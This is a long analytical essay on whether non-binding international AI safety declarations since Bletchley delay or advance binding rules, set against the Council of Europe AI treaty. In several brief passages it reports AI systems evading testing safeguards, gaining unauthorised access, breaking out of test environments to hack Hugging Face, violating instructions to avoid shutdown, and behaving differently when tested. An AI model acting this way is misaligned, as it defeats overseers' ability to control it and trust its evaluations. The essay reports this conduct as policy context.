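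Others write about what companies gain. AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, objected to world leaders lending legitimacy to the Bletchley summit. It called Rishi Sunak's decision to interview Elon Musk there an alarm bell for safety engineers, because of Musk's record at Tesla and Twitter.

### The argument in four premises

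None of these critics sets out the full causal argument, but most of them rely on some version of it:

1. Leaders gain credit when they sign a declaration. The critics have some evidence for this.
2. A weak declaration costs its signatories almost nothing. The critics have good evidence for this, with some exceptions.
3. Once leaders have the credit, pressure on them to do more falls. The critics mostly assume this.
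4. With less pressure, binding rules come later, end up weaker or never arrive. The critics can point to missing rules, but they assume the cause.

Leaders try to claim credit for declarations. Sunak called the Bletchley Declaration a "landmark achievement" and said that Britain was "once again leading the world", according to ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*. In the ministerial press release *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*, Ed Husic announced that his country had put its name to new global initiatives. Press releases show that politicians wanted credit, but not whether voters or journalists gave it to them. DeSouza thought that Sunak had pulled off a political feat, though the rest of her article was about how little substance lay behind it.

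The New Delhi summit offers the best evidence that governments can sign a declaration without committing to much. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said on the Friday of the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The United States still endorsed the declaration, which came out the next day, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Kratsios evidently saw no conflict between his statement and the endorsement, and there may have been none, since the declaration relies on voluntary measures.

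Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told reporters that such wide endorsement, and the American signature in particular, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". She may well be right about New Delhi, but wide support does not reliably show that an agreement is weak. Nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into factories.

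The first two premises are also in tension. Signing a declaration would earn a government little credit if everyone knew that it required nothing. The argument works best if the audience overestimates the text, or if leaders earn the credit for something else. At Bletchley, getting China and the United States to agree on anything about AI was arguably an achievement, even if the text was weak. But most of the credit for that would go to Britain as the host, so the other signatories would have little to deflect criticism that they had failed to act.

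Signing a declaration can also have drawbacks for a government. The United States and Britain refused to endorse the Paris statement, though it imposed no legal duty. If signing had no drawbacks and brought even a little praise, we would expect them to have signed. Perhaps refusing won them more approval from the audiences they cared about. Or perhaps governments expect others to hold them to non-binding declarations, in which case declarations have more force than the critics suggest.

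A desire for credit can also lead governments to do more than sign declarations. DeSouza observed that Biden had "beat Sunak to the punch" by announcing his executive order two days before the Bletchley summit. If Biden chose the date because of the summit, competition for attention may have sped up a measure that directed federal agencies to act. The timing is weak evidence of this at best, since American officials must have begun drafting such a long order well before.

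### The same calls, three years apart

In October 2026, a former head of the digital research branch of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, argued that governments keep making the same promises. The essay, which the Melbourne site VicNews republished from The Conversation as *Why a decade of AI safety promises keep failing to bite* (2026), began with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology companies had signed days earlier. It found international calls for AI safety in 2023 and 2026 strikingly similar.

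El Español's column *La inteligencia artificial se autorregula. Y nosotros, tranquilos* ("Artificial intelligence regulates itself, and we stay calm", 2026) follows the essay closely. It asks why leaders needed to repeat in 2026 what they had agreed in 2023, and notes that they were again asking for common standards, human oversight and cooperation.

The most prominent call of 2026 is only partly a repeat. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 political leaders behind it, among them those of Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore. Like Bletchley, it binds nobody. But it asks for much more:

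| | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Call for Control, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Encourages companies to be open about their plans to measure harmful capabilities | Mandatory testing before deployment |
| Outside scrutiny | Leaves transparency to the context | Independent evaluators with enough access to assess risks |
| Incidents | No reporting system | Systems for sharing reports of serious incidents |
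| Institutions | A supported network of scientific research | UN members to explore a body that could set standards and enable verification |
| United States, China, Britain and France | All took part | None listed as a signatory at the launch |

The last row supports the critics' case more than the similar wording does. Four governments that are very important to frontier AI accepted the mild text but did not sign the demanding one, though it remained open for signature and they may have had other reasons for staying out. The 2026 initiative also came partly from Finland and Norway, neither of which had been party to Bletchley, so it was not simply the same governments repeating the same promise.

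Repeated declarations are weak evidence that declarations delay binding rules. Leaders might repeat them because each one relieves the pressure for a law only temporarily, but also because no binding rule was ever available or because governments are moving slowly towards one. Recent events probably explain much of leaders' renewed alarm, since the signatories referred to AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Their 2026 call therefore doesn't rule out that Bletchley had made leaders complacent before those events.

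The repetition is clearer in company pledges. According to El Español, the White House accord begins with the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and four of its six signatories already belonged to the Partnership on AI, an industry alliance founded a decade earlier. In the Center for AI Safety newsletter *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) judged that the accord added little to existing commitments, though it left open the possibility of legislation. By early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia had signed another voluntary text, the Dumfries House Principles. Alex LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that these ten principles grew out of a meeting King Charles III had convened.

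Evidence about these company pledges does not easily apply to declarations by governments, because a company may sign a pledge to prevent regulation of its own business, while a government that signs a declaration can still regulate at any time.

### Critics who have not relaxed

An obvious objection to the critics is that the people who follow declarations most closely ought to be the first lulled by them, yet they have kept pressing for more. Transformer's writer came away from Paris demanding meaningful international agreements, and Amnesty criticised the first and fourth summits on similar grounds.

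Campaigners have also built support for binding rules in Britain, the country that started the summits. Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, wrote that his group, ControlAI, had briefed more than 150 lawmakers there in little more than a year, and that 112 of them had supported its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence. The figures are ControlAI's own, and lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably more sympathetic than the rest. The figures show that such a campaign was still possible after the Bletchley Declaration, but not how many lawmakers would have joined if the government could not have pointed to a summit.

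The critics can reply that the people at risk of being lulled are ministers, not campaigners. Ministers decide whether to introduce a bill, so the critics' case should be judged by what ministers do. Transformer complained that experts were sounding the alarm while governments "simply won't listen". El Español described ceremonies that let leaders go home with a clear conscience.

This is a good reply, but it relies on a minister who can point to a summit, whereas Perle's lulling critique relied on a complacent public. The new version is easier to believe but harder to check, since ministers seldom announce that they have dropped a bill because a declaration made it unnecessary. The best evidence would be a minister citing a declaration as a reason to wait, and Nolan and Maryam, Transformer and Csernatoni do not quote one.

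The critics also give leaders some of the credit they say leaders want. Weaver, Csernatoni and Transformer all praised Bletchley before asking for more. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, called the Paris statement's failure to address catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer. A year later he told reporters that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that having any commitments at all mattered most. He may have been polite or relieved, but the New Delhi text also said very little about catastrophic risk. A minister could reasonably conclude that a weak declaration would earn some praise even from a severe critic.

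The critics' test can be applied to Australia. After signing the Bletchley Declaration, Husic kept developing mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, a project that took two and a half years of consultation and expert advice. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, wrote that the consultation had found existing laws inadequate. The proposal would have imposed basic duties of fairness, accountability and transparency on suppliers and users of AI in high-impact settings. Fraser wrote that it "evaporated" when Tim Ayres replaced Husic in a May 2025 reshuffle. The government gave almost no explanation for abandoning it.

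Critics can fairly say that a signatory dropped a binding rule and faced few consequences. But signing had not satisfied Husic, who was still pursuing the guardrails when he lost his job 18 months later, and Fraser links their disappearance to the change of minister. The government gave almost no explanation, which suggests it was under little pressure, since heavy pressure would probably have forced it to give reasons. However, the pressure might have been just as low if Australia had never signed anything.

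## The defenders' case: declarations create a shared language for risk

Most defenders of AI declarations accept that they aren't binding. They argue that governments cannot write a rule about a danger until they roughly agree on what the danger is, and that a declaration is an easy way for countries that distrust each other to reach that agreement. On this view, a declaration should be judged by how officials and scientists later use its terms.

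### Support with conditions attached

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, gave one of the earliest defences in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, calling the declaration an important step forward. He thought it showed an international consensus that frontier AI carries significant risks, and that future systems could do catastrophic harm if developers did not prioritise safety. Countries as different as Kenya, the United States and China had accepted this, which he took as a sign of "far more room for agreement than is often perceived".

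But he added that the test would be whether governments cooperated on concrete steps. He wanted the Seoul summit to reach consensus on international standards and monitoring, and to decide which standards had to be international and which each country could set itself. Governments have mostly failed that test so far, as the missing risk thresholds at Paris showed.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most cited researchers in AI, made a similar argument about the companies' pledge at Seoul. He told Tech Monitor (2024) that it was an important step towards an international governance regime, but that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". A minister who cites the pledge as a reason to delay a law therefore cannot claim his support. Bengio also has a personal stake in the argument, since he has led both of the scientific reports that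 defenders cite most often.

The most detailed version comes from another Cambridge researcher, Belfield (2024), who described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* how existing bodies could grow into an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Government institutes would test frontier models and build up their network, and the summits would develop safeguards. The agency would then monitor whether countries complied, and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Belfield expected the early structures to create pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards. He conceded that all this might take decades, as it did with nuclear energy, which would be too slow if governments had about two years, as Transformer feared.

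### The price of getting rivals to sign

Forrester's *The UK AI Safety Summit Was Both A Success And A Missed* (2023) granted that many people found the Bletchley text bland, but argued that China, the United States and the EU all signed it because it was bland. In his Fortune column *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it’s a solid start*, Meyer (2023) did not expect firm commitments from the first compromise of its kind between "frenemies and outright rivals". He valued the text mainly as a snapshot of how 28 countries and the EU understood AI's promises and risks.

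The stricter 2026 Call for Control, which neither the United States nor China had signed at its launch, is better evidence for this trade-off than China's absence from the smaller statement on testing. The testing statement asked for more, but Britain may have kept China out, in which case China's absence doesn't show what it would have accepted. Meyer reported that Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, had said it "might not be appropriate" for China to join some sessions among like-minded countries.

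Even if the trade-off is real, it matters more for treaties than for national laws. A treaty on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China, so a vocabulary that both accept is worth some vagueness. But the British and Australian parliaments don't need China's agreement to regulate companies at home.

### From agreed words to law

Defenders seldom spell out every step from a shared vocabulary to a rule, but the route they have in mind is roughly this:

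1. Governments agree on names for the dangers that concern them.
2. Experts in different countries use those names to collect evidence and compare it.
3. The experts use the shared evidence to design common tests, and agree on what counts as a pass.
4. Legislators or treaty negotiators make the tests compulsory.

At Seoul, for example, ministers listed deceiving people among the ways a model might evade human oversight. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) defined deception as an AI system systematically misleading humans or other agents about its knowledge, plans or capabilities. With a definition like that, laboratories in Seoul and London can work out whether they have seen the same behaviour.

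A common test would have to specify the model's instructions and tools, the number of trials and the scoring method. Without one, a law requiring developers to check for deception would let each company choose a check that its own model passes.

The panel found that jurisdictions do not yet have comparable evaluation standards. Companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so even a test that everyone agreed on might not measure how they behave in ordinary use.

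Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN's telecommunications agency, has argued that standards can turn broad safety commitments into practical requirements (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). But Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, has said that consensus has become much harder to reach in a fragmented world (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

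Regulators can also come to share terms without a declaration. Belfield noted that President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act both used a threshold of training computation to single out models for extra scrutiny. This precise piece of shared risk language did not come from the summits, since Biden's order came before Bletchley.

The route also has a timing problem, because it puts evidence before law. The UN panel warned of an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act. A government that waited for each step to finish would cause the delay that critics fear, even if it had good reasons to wait.

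### The International AI Safety Report

Participants at Bletchley backed a scientific assessment, led by Bengio, of the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. It became the International AI Safety Report. An interim edition came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In a UK government press release, Bengio described the report as "a common basis for policymakers around the world".

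Rishi Sunak had proposed a report of this kind in a speech the week before the Bletchley summit. But Britain could not have produced an international report alone, and it secured other governments' support at the summit. The report probably exists because of the summit, but it is less clear that the declaration's wording mattered, because a summit that ended without an agreed text might have produced the report too.

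There is some evidence that the report has given people common terms. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarised a July 2026 meeting on AI cooperation. Participants saw different international forums converging on the same risks, including biosecurity, labour market disruption and cyberattacks, and partly credited Bengio's report and the UN panel's. These were anonymous impressions from people who follow AI policy professionally.

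The phrase "evidence dilemma" is easier to trace. The UN panel took it from the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which it cites repeatedly. A term from a report that began at a 28-country summit now appears in one written for all 193 UN members. But Bengio led the first report and co-chairs the panel that wrote the second, so he may have brought the phrase with him without governments having adopted it.

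### The AI safety institutes

The Bletchley declaration caused neither the creation of the British AI Safety Institute nor its initial funding, though people often credit the summit with the institute. The institute was announced in October 2023, before the summit began, and the British government had put £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute that spring. In DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), Konstantinos Komaitis still named the institute as the summit's practical deliverable. Tech Monitor listed it among the initiatives that countries had launched since Bletchley, though it correctly dated the announcement to October.

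The summit's role in creating the American institute is harder to judge. The US government chose to announce it at the summit, and the White House said the institute would work with its British counterpart. The summit probably affected the timing and may have prompted the idea. Congress then gave the institute about $10 million for 2024, a tenth or less of what Britain had spent on its taskforce.

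A non-binding text can more plausibly be credited with the international network of institutes. In an annex to their declaration, the leaders at Seoul stated their ambition to build one, and the members Belfield listed four months later are exactly the parties to that declaration. He wrote before the network first met in November 2024, so he may have taken the list from the declaration.

The institutes depend on companies for access to models. According to Tanner and colleagues, the American institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to evaluate models before deployment. No Seoul text requires a company to sign or continue such an agreement.

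Both governments have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, just after the Paris summit, and the United States' became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The American institute's work continued under the new name, with three of its five testing agreements coming after the change.

A June 2026 executive order that could matter more set up a separate voluntary arrangement in which developers give the American government up to 30 days' access to some frontier models before release. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave the institute's parent agency only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether this arrangement would connect to the institute's testing. The Seoul texts gave other countries no say in that decision.

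### The UN panel's report

The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue are the clearest products of non-binding texts. Governments promised them in the 2024 Global Digital Compact and created them through General Assembly resolution 79/325, according to a United Nations (2026) announcement. Without such texts, the UN would have had no mandate for either. Bletchley played a smaller part because the UN was already pursuing its own process, with an advisory body on AI that Secretary-General António Guterres had convened in 2023.

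The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after about three months' work. Its main warning was that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. It reported that AI systems in laboratory settings had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking.

The panel's members include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian. They said they broadly agreed with the findings, though not with every point. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised how quickly experts from different countries had reached consensus on core issues, and called the result a template for the Global Dialogue. This is good support for the claim that experts from rival states can agree on evidence. It is weaker support for the claim that their governments can, because members serve in a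 personal capacity.

Defenders also value a written record of the evidence. "We can no longer say we did not know," Guterres said at the launch, according to UN News (2026). Such a record makes it harder for ministers to claim ignorance, but they can still read the warning and do nothing. The co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, offered no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's work.

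The panel sounded like the critics when it warned that governance risked becoming symbolic without effective measurement. It had counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, few of which measure real-world effects. It called discussions at the AI summits and similar venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and it preferred a mix of binding law and softer measures.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubted that a panel can supply neutral terms, arguing that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is a political choice. For instance, the panel describes the concentration of AI in a few companies as a risk but treats the rapid spread of those companies' products as a benefit. This objection is weaker for narrow terms like deception, because people with different politics can still check whether a model misled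 its users.

### The first Global Dialogue

Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, along with more than 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reported that co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia had hoped for AI's "San Francisco moment". Governments signed the UN Charter, a binding treaty, in San Francisco in 1945.

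The co-chairs in Geneva produced a summary whose recurring themes were global divides in AI, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and cooperation. Some participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the discussion was abstract, while others saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance.

Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that recent political momentum was unlikely to change anything material at the UN in the short run. He thought governments might give the bodies "more teeth" at the review due in 2027 or 2028. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among all 193 members was "almost impossible". She also urged governments not to wait for it before protecting children, according to Donmez (2026)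 in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*. A defender of declarations can agree with her, since the texts contain no request that governments delay their own laws. Finding out whether governments have delayed anyway would require examining the laws that signatories passed.

### The same words with different meanings

Governments can agree on a word and mean different things by it, and the summit titles suggest that they have stopped using the word "safety". Britain held an AI Safety Summit in 2023, France an AI Action Summit in 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in 2026. The word is also missing from the New Delhi text.

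Governments that still say "safety" often mean something new by it. The Seoul ministers were worried about weapons and models that escape human oversight. In June 2026 at Évian, leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, used "safety-by-design" in a call for a safer digital space for minors. Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge at Geneva the following month. Protecting children is a good reason to regulate AI, but testing whether a chatbot suits a ten-year-old won't show whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

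Priorities also differ. In written submissions before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, emphasized inclusion and benefit in its headline. The American representative stressed adoption and economic growth.

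Even the phrase "shared language" has this problem. When the UN panel's report came out, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said it put certain realities into "a shared scientific language for the first time" (United Nations, 2026). He was talking about how AI's benefits go to places that already have strong institutions, skills and data. Bengio, quoted in the same press release, was talking about catastrophic harm.

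Defenders can reply that experts' vocabulary matters more than politicians' and has drifted less. In September 2026 the UN panel published a brief on AI agents (systems that act on their own to reach a goal), after agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. Experts already had terms for loss of control. Shared terms help them compare evidence and design tests, but only governments can make a test compulsory, and governments' vocabulary has drifted the most.

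The declarations haven't built on each other much either. Komaitis pointed out that the New Delhi text mentions neither the UN panel nor the Global Dialogue, though the General Assembly had created both six months earlier. If governments were steadily adding to a common vocabulary, a text with nearly 90 endorsements would probably refer to the panel set up to supply the evidence.

Governments are talking about AI more. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reported that AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly that September, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The spread of chatbots and the summer's security incidents would explain much of that increase even without declarations.

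The same week, Kratsios repeated his New Delhi position at the Security Council, saying that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He opposes binding international rules, but he seems to share the defenders' belief that dialogue can lead to them. His warning also means that the United States, one of the two countries whose signatures justified the bland wording at Bletchley, intends to prevent dialogue from leading to such rules.

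## The third view: there was no binding agreement to displace

The third view is that declarations neither delayed a binding international agreement on AI nor brought one closer, because the leading AI states would not have accepted a treaty anyway. Its main support is the American position that Kratsios described. If this view is right, critics are wrong to blame declarations for the lack of a treaty, and defenders are wrong to expect one that those states will join.

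### American refusals

President Trump was even blunter than Kratsios. On 22 September 2026 he told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said. But in the same debate, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and President Lula of Brazil said it would be an "unforgivable historical omission" not to regulate AI and the big technology companies.

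Yet the United States had endorsed the New Delhi text seven months earlier. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary by researchers who attended the summit, suggested that the endorsement might show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though the administration rejects binding international rules and new international bodies. It noted that in the speech where Kratsios rejected global governance, he also called regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national policy. He may object more to rules that other countries help write than to rules in general.

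This reading is cautious and plausible. The voluntary accord that Trump signed with six companies days after his UN speech fits it too.

The same pattern counts against the critics' view that governments use declarations as an excuse to avoid binding rules. We would expect a government doing this to say that a declaration had made binding rules unnecessary. Trump and Kratsios instead said openly that they did not want binding international rules, and it is hard to see how the New Delhi text made it easier for them to refuse.

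### Why some people think a treaty premature or harmful

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises several other arguments against pursuing binding international rules now. Its "middle powers" are influential countries, plus the EU, that host no developer of frontier models.

The sceptic Anton Leicht argues that no international instrument can bind an American government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative. He also thinks that middle powers never had much chance of restraining frontier developers through their own laws, and that trying is now counterproductive. These countries already suffer much of the disruption from AI while capturing few of the gains. He thinks they should work instead on how people and companies deploy AI.

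Researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, see binding coordination as blocked rather than undesirable. In their view, private firms hold the data on what models can do, rivalry between states rules out binding commitments, and international institutions cannot enforce anything. The researchers expected this to change only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments could build on existing institutions. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was arguably a small crisis of this kind. It helped produce another non-binding text, the Call for Control, within about two months, though that is very little time for a treaty.

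Hodes, a more hopeful sceptic, expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared assessments, common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. This resembles the defenders' route from shared words to rules, but it doesn't have to end in a treaty.

Some people objected to a binding treaty before any of the summits. In 2021 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, consulted more than 200 participants about a possible AI treaty. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reports broad support for making it binding. But some respondents, particularly from companies and technical communities, feared that rigid rules would stifle innovation or fall behind the technology. Others argued that voluntary self-regulation could complement binding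 measures or even replace them. Governments nevertheless went on to negotiate a treaty.

### A treaty negotiated alongside the summits

Trump's statements in 2026 cannot show what the United States would have accepted in 2023, when Biden was president. The Council of Europe's talks are better evidence. They produced the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, the first international treaty on AI designed to be legally binding.

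Governments began negotiating a binding agreement on AI in earnest in spring 2023, about six months before Bletchley. They finished the text in March 2024 and adopted it on 17 May, four days before the Seoul summit opened. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign it that September. The simplest version of the third view is therefore wrong, because several governments worked on this agreement while they were also drafting declarations.

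The delays that Hoxtell documents had little to do with declarations. European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks in 2022 because the EU was still working out its AI Act, and they received their negotiating mandate only that November. American officials lacked a comprehensive domestic law to guide their position. Work on a binding law therefore delayed a binding treaty, although the law later gave the EU a ready-made way to comply with the treaty.

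The Council of Europe sets out what a state takes on by ratifying. It must ensure that the AI activities the treaty covers respect seven principles:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and protection of personal data
- transparency and oversight
- accountability and responsibility
- reliability
- safe innovation

The state must also ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, can get enough information to challenge a decision based on one, and can complain to a competent authority. It must repeatedly assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and take steps to reduce them. Its authorities must be able to ban or suspend certain uses of AI. Once the treaty is in force, officials from the states that have joined will meet as a Conference of the Parties to review how far those states are carrying it out.

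These duties address much of Amnesty's complaint about Bletchley. Someone who wrongly lost a benefit because of an automated system would have a procedure for challenging the decision, though the treaty applies existing rights to AI and creates no new ones.

The treaty would do much less for people worried about frontier AI. It does not apply to national defence, and it generally excludes research and development, except where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that trained a dangerous model and kept it in its own laboratory might fall largely outside the treaty.

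### The disputes over companies and national security

Whether to cover private companies was one of the most contentious questions in the talks. EU officials wanted the treaty to cover them by default, with states able to opt out. American officials wanted it to cover public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, and to let each state choose whether to include other companies. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the Americans.

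The American negotiators said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only on public use of AI. Hoxtell attributes their position to domestic politics and the executive branch's limited legal authority over private companies. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, thought the United States might have left the talks if it had not got its way.

Hoxtell writes that the American approach prevailed, but the treaty does not exempt companies entirely. Each party must address the risks from private companies in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and must declare how it will do so, either by applying the treaty's principles to them directly or by taking other measures. Norway chose to apply the principles directly, the EU said it would do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures". That phrase is loose enough for a government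 to argue that its existing laws are sufficient.

Hoxtell's interviewees said that American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that countries such as China could not join without accepting limits there. The European Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU governments insisted on keeping national security outside the AI Act as well. The Americans gave way, and the treaty lets states exempt such activities as long as they respect international law. This account conflicts with that of Nolan and Maryam of Amnesty, who had accused Britain and the United States of seeking loopholes for national security. Hoxtell does not name the interviewees, and some may have wanted to present their own side well.

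The dispute over companies is the best evidence of what kind of agreement was possible in 2023. The Biden administration would accept binding international rules for its own agencies but not for private companies, which build the frontier models. The third view therefore holds in a narrower form: the United States would not have joined a treaty binding American AI developers, even under a president who favored treaties. These talks were about human rights, so they are weaker evidence about a treaty on catastrophic risk. But the limits on the executive's authority over companies would have been a problem for that treaty too.

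### Signed but not in force

By 23 October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty database. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reported that the European Parliament had approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

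The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. According to LexBlog, it then enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, the treaty could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027, so it is not in force in December 2026.

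Signing a treaty has some legal effect, because Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires signatories to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* ("Signing is easy, complying is harder"), a 2026 article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the AI treaty "expressive hard law", because its form is binding but its effect so far is mostly to send a signal. Governments gain a reputation for supporting AI rules without having to change their own laws immediately.

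Critics complain that declarations let governments take credit without accepting obligations. A government can do almost the same by signing a treaty and not ratifying it, so banning declarations from summits wouldn't remove the temptation.

Portfolio suggests two reasons for the delay. Ratification may require a vote in parliament, legal checks and new domestic rules, which take time. Governments may also worry that the Conference of the Parties could gradually build common expectations about how they should regulate AI, while their competitors remained free of them. Hoxtell judged American ratification "highly unlikely" under Trump, but in November 2025 still thought the treaty would probably get its five ratifications; eleven months later, it had one.

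European negotiators accepted a looser text partly to attract countries outside Europe, especially the United States, which has so far signed the treaty but not ratified it.

### The September 2026 call

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders made three demands, each addressed to a different group. They asked companies for mandatory testing and independent evaluation. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share incident reports and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

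The 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, since both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. They included the leaders of the Netherlands, Spain, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and the foreign minister of Türkiye.

The demands are softer than they first appear. The leaders asked companies for "mandatory" testing but did not say who would require it. They asked UN members only to "explore" an institution, and did not ask for a treaty. They could have asked for one without winning over the United States, China, Britain or France, none of which had signed. They may have held back because they hoped others would sign later, or because some of them did not want a treaty either.

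Trump rejected international control of AI the day after the launch. Guterres welcomed the call and supported exploring an institution. But Hindustan Times pointed out that the call created no agency, thresholds or testing regime, and that governments would have to negotiate all of these.

Others wanted governments to act without waiting for the UN. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) responded on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a group he heads that campaigns on AI risk. He wanted every country to license AI systems, make companies liable for harm, stop work on the most dangerous capabilities and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A government could do most of this through its own laws, but it would need another country's cooperation to halt work there.

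Some of the signatories could also have brought the Council of Europe treaty closer to taking effect. Canada and three Council of Europe members, Norway, Iceland and Moldova, had signed the treaty but had not ratified it by 23 October. Ratification by these four countries, added to the EU's, would meet both conditions for bringing it into force. American or Chinese refusal does not explain why they had not ratified. But the treaty would not make testing of frontier models mandatory, so they could sincerely want what the call demands and still treat the treaty as a low priority.

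### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, scientists and public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer or user may cross. In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues described an agreement on which AI capabilities to prohibit as still to come. Neither the New Delhi text nor the Global Call lists prohibited capabilities. After Trump's speech, a global agreement that included the United States would have required him to reverse his position within about three months.

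Governments also have little practice at writing this sort of rule. Schwab and colleagues found that, in the 20 jurisdictions they studied, prohibitions covered what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A ban on using AI for fraud applies after someone misuses a system, but a ban on models that can copy themselves without permission would have to apply to the developer before anyone was harmed, and somebody would have to test for the ability.

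### Which binding options were open

A universal treaty limiting frontier AI was probably out of reach throughout. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) outlines what one might involve, assuming that NATO members and China would sign a cap on the computing power used to train a model. They would have to agree on how to verify the cap, when to raise it and how a country could leave. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing the cap. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with about four months' notice.

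Finke assumes, pessimistically, that signatories could not shut down each other's AI development. In that case the great powers would comply with a universal treaty mainly to protect their reputations, which is also the main reason to honour a declaration. The treaty might therefore differ less from a declaration than its legal form suggests, unless it had strong verification and enforcement.

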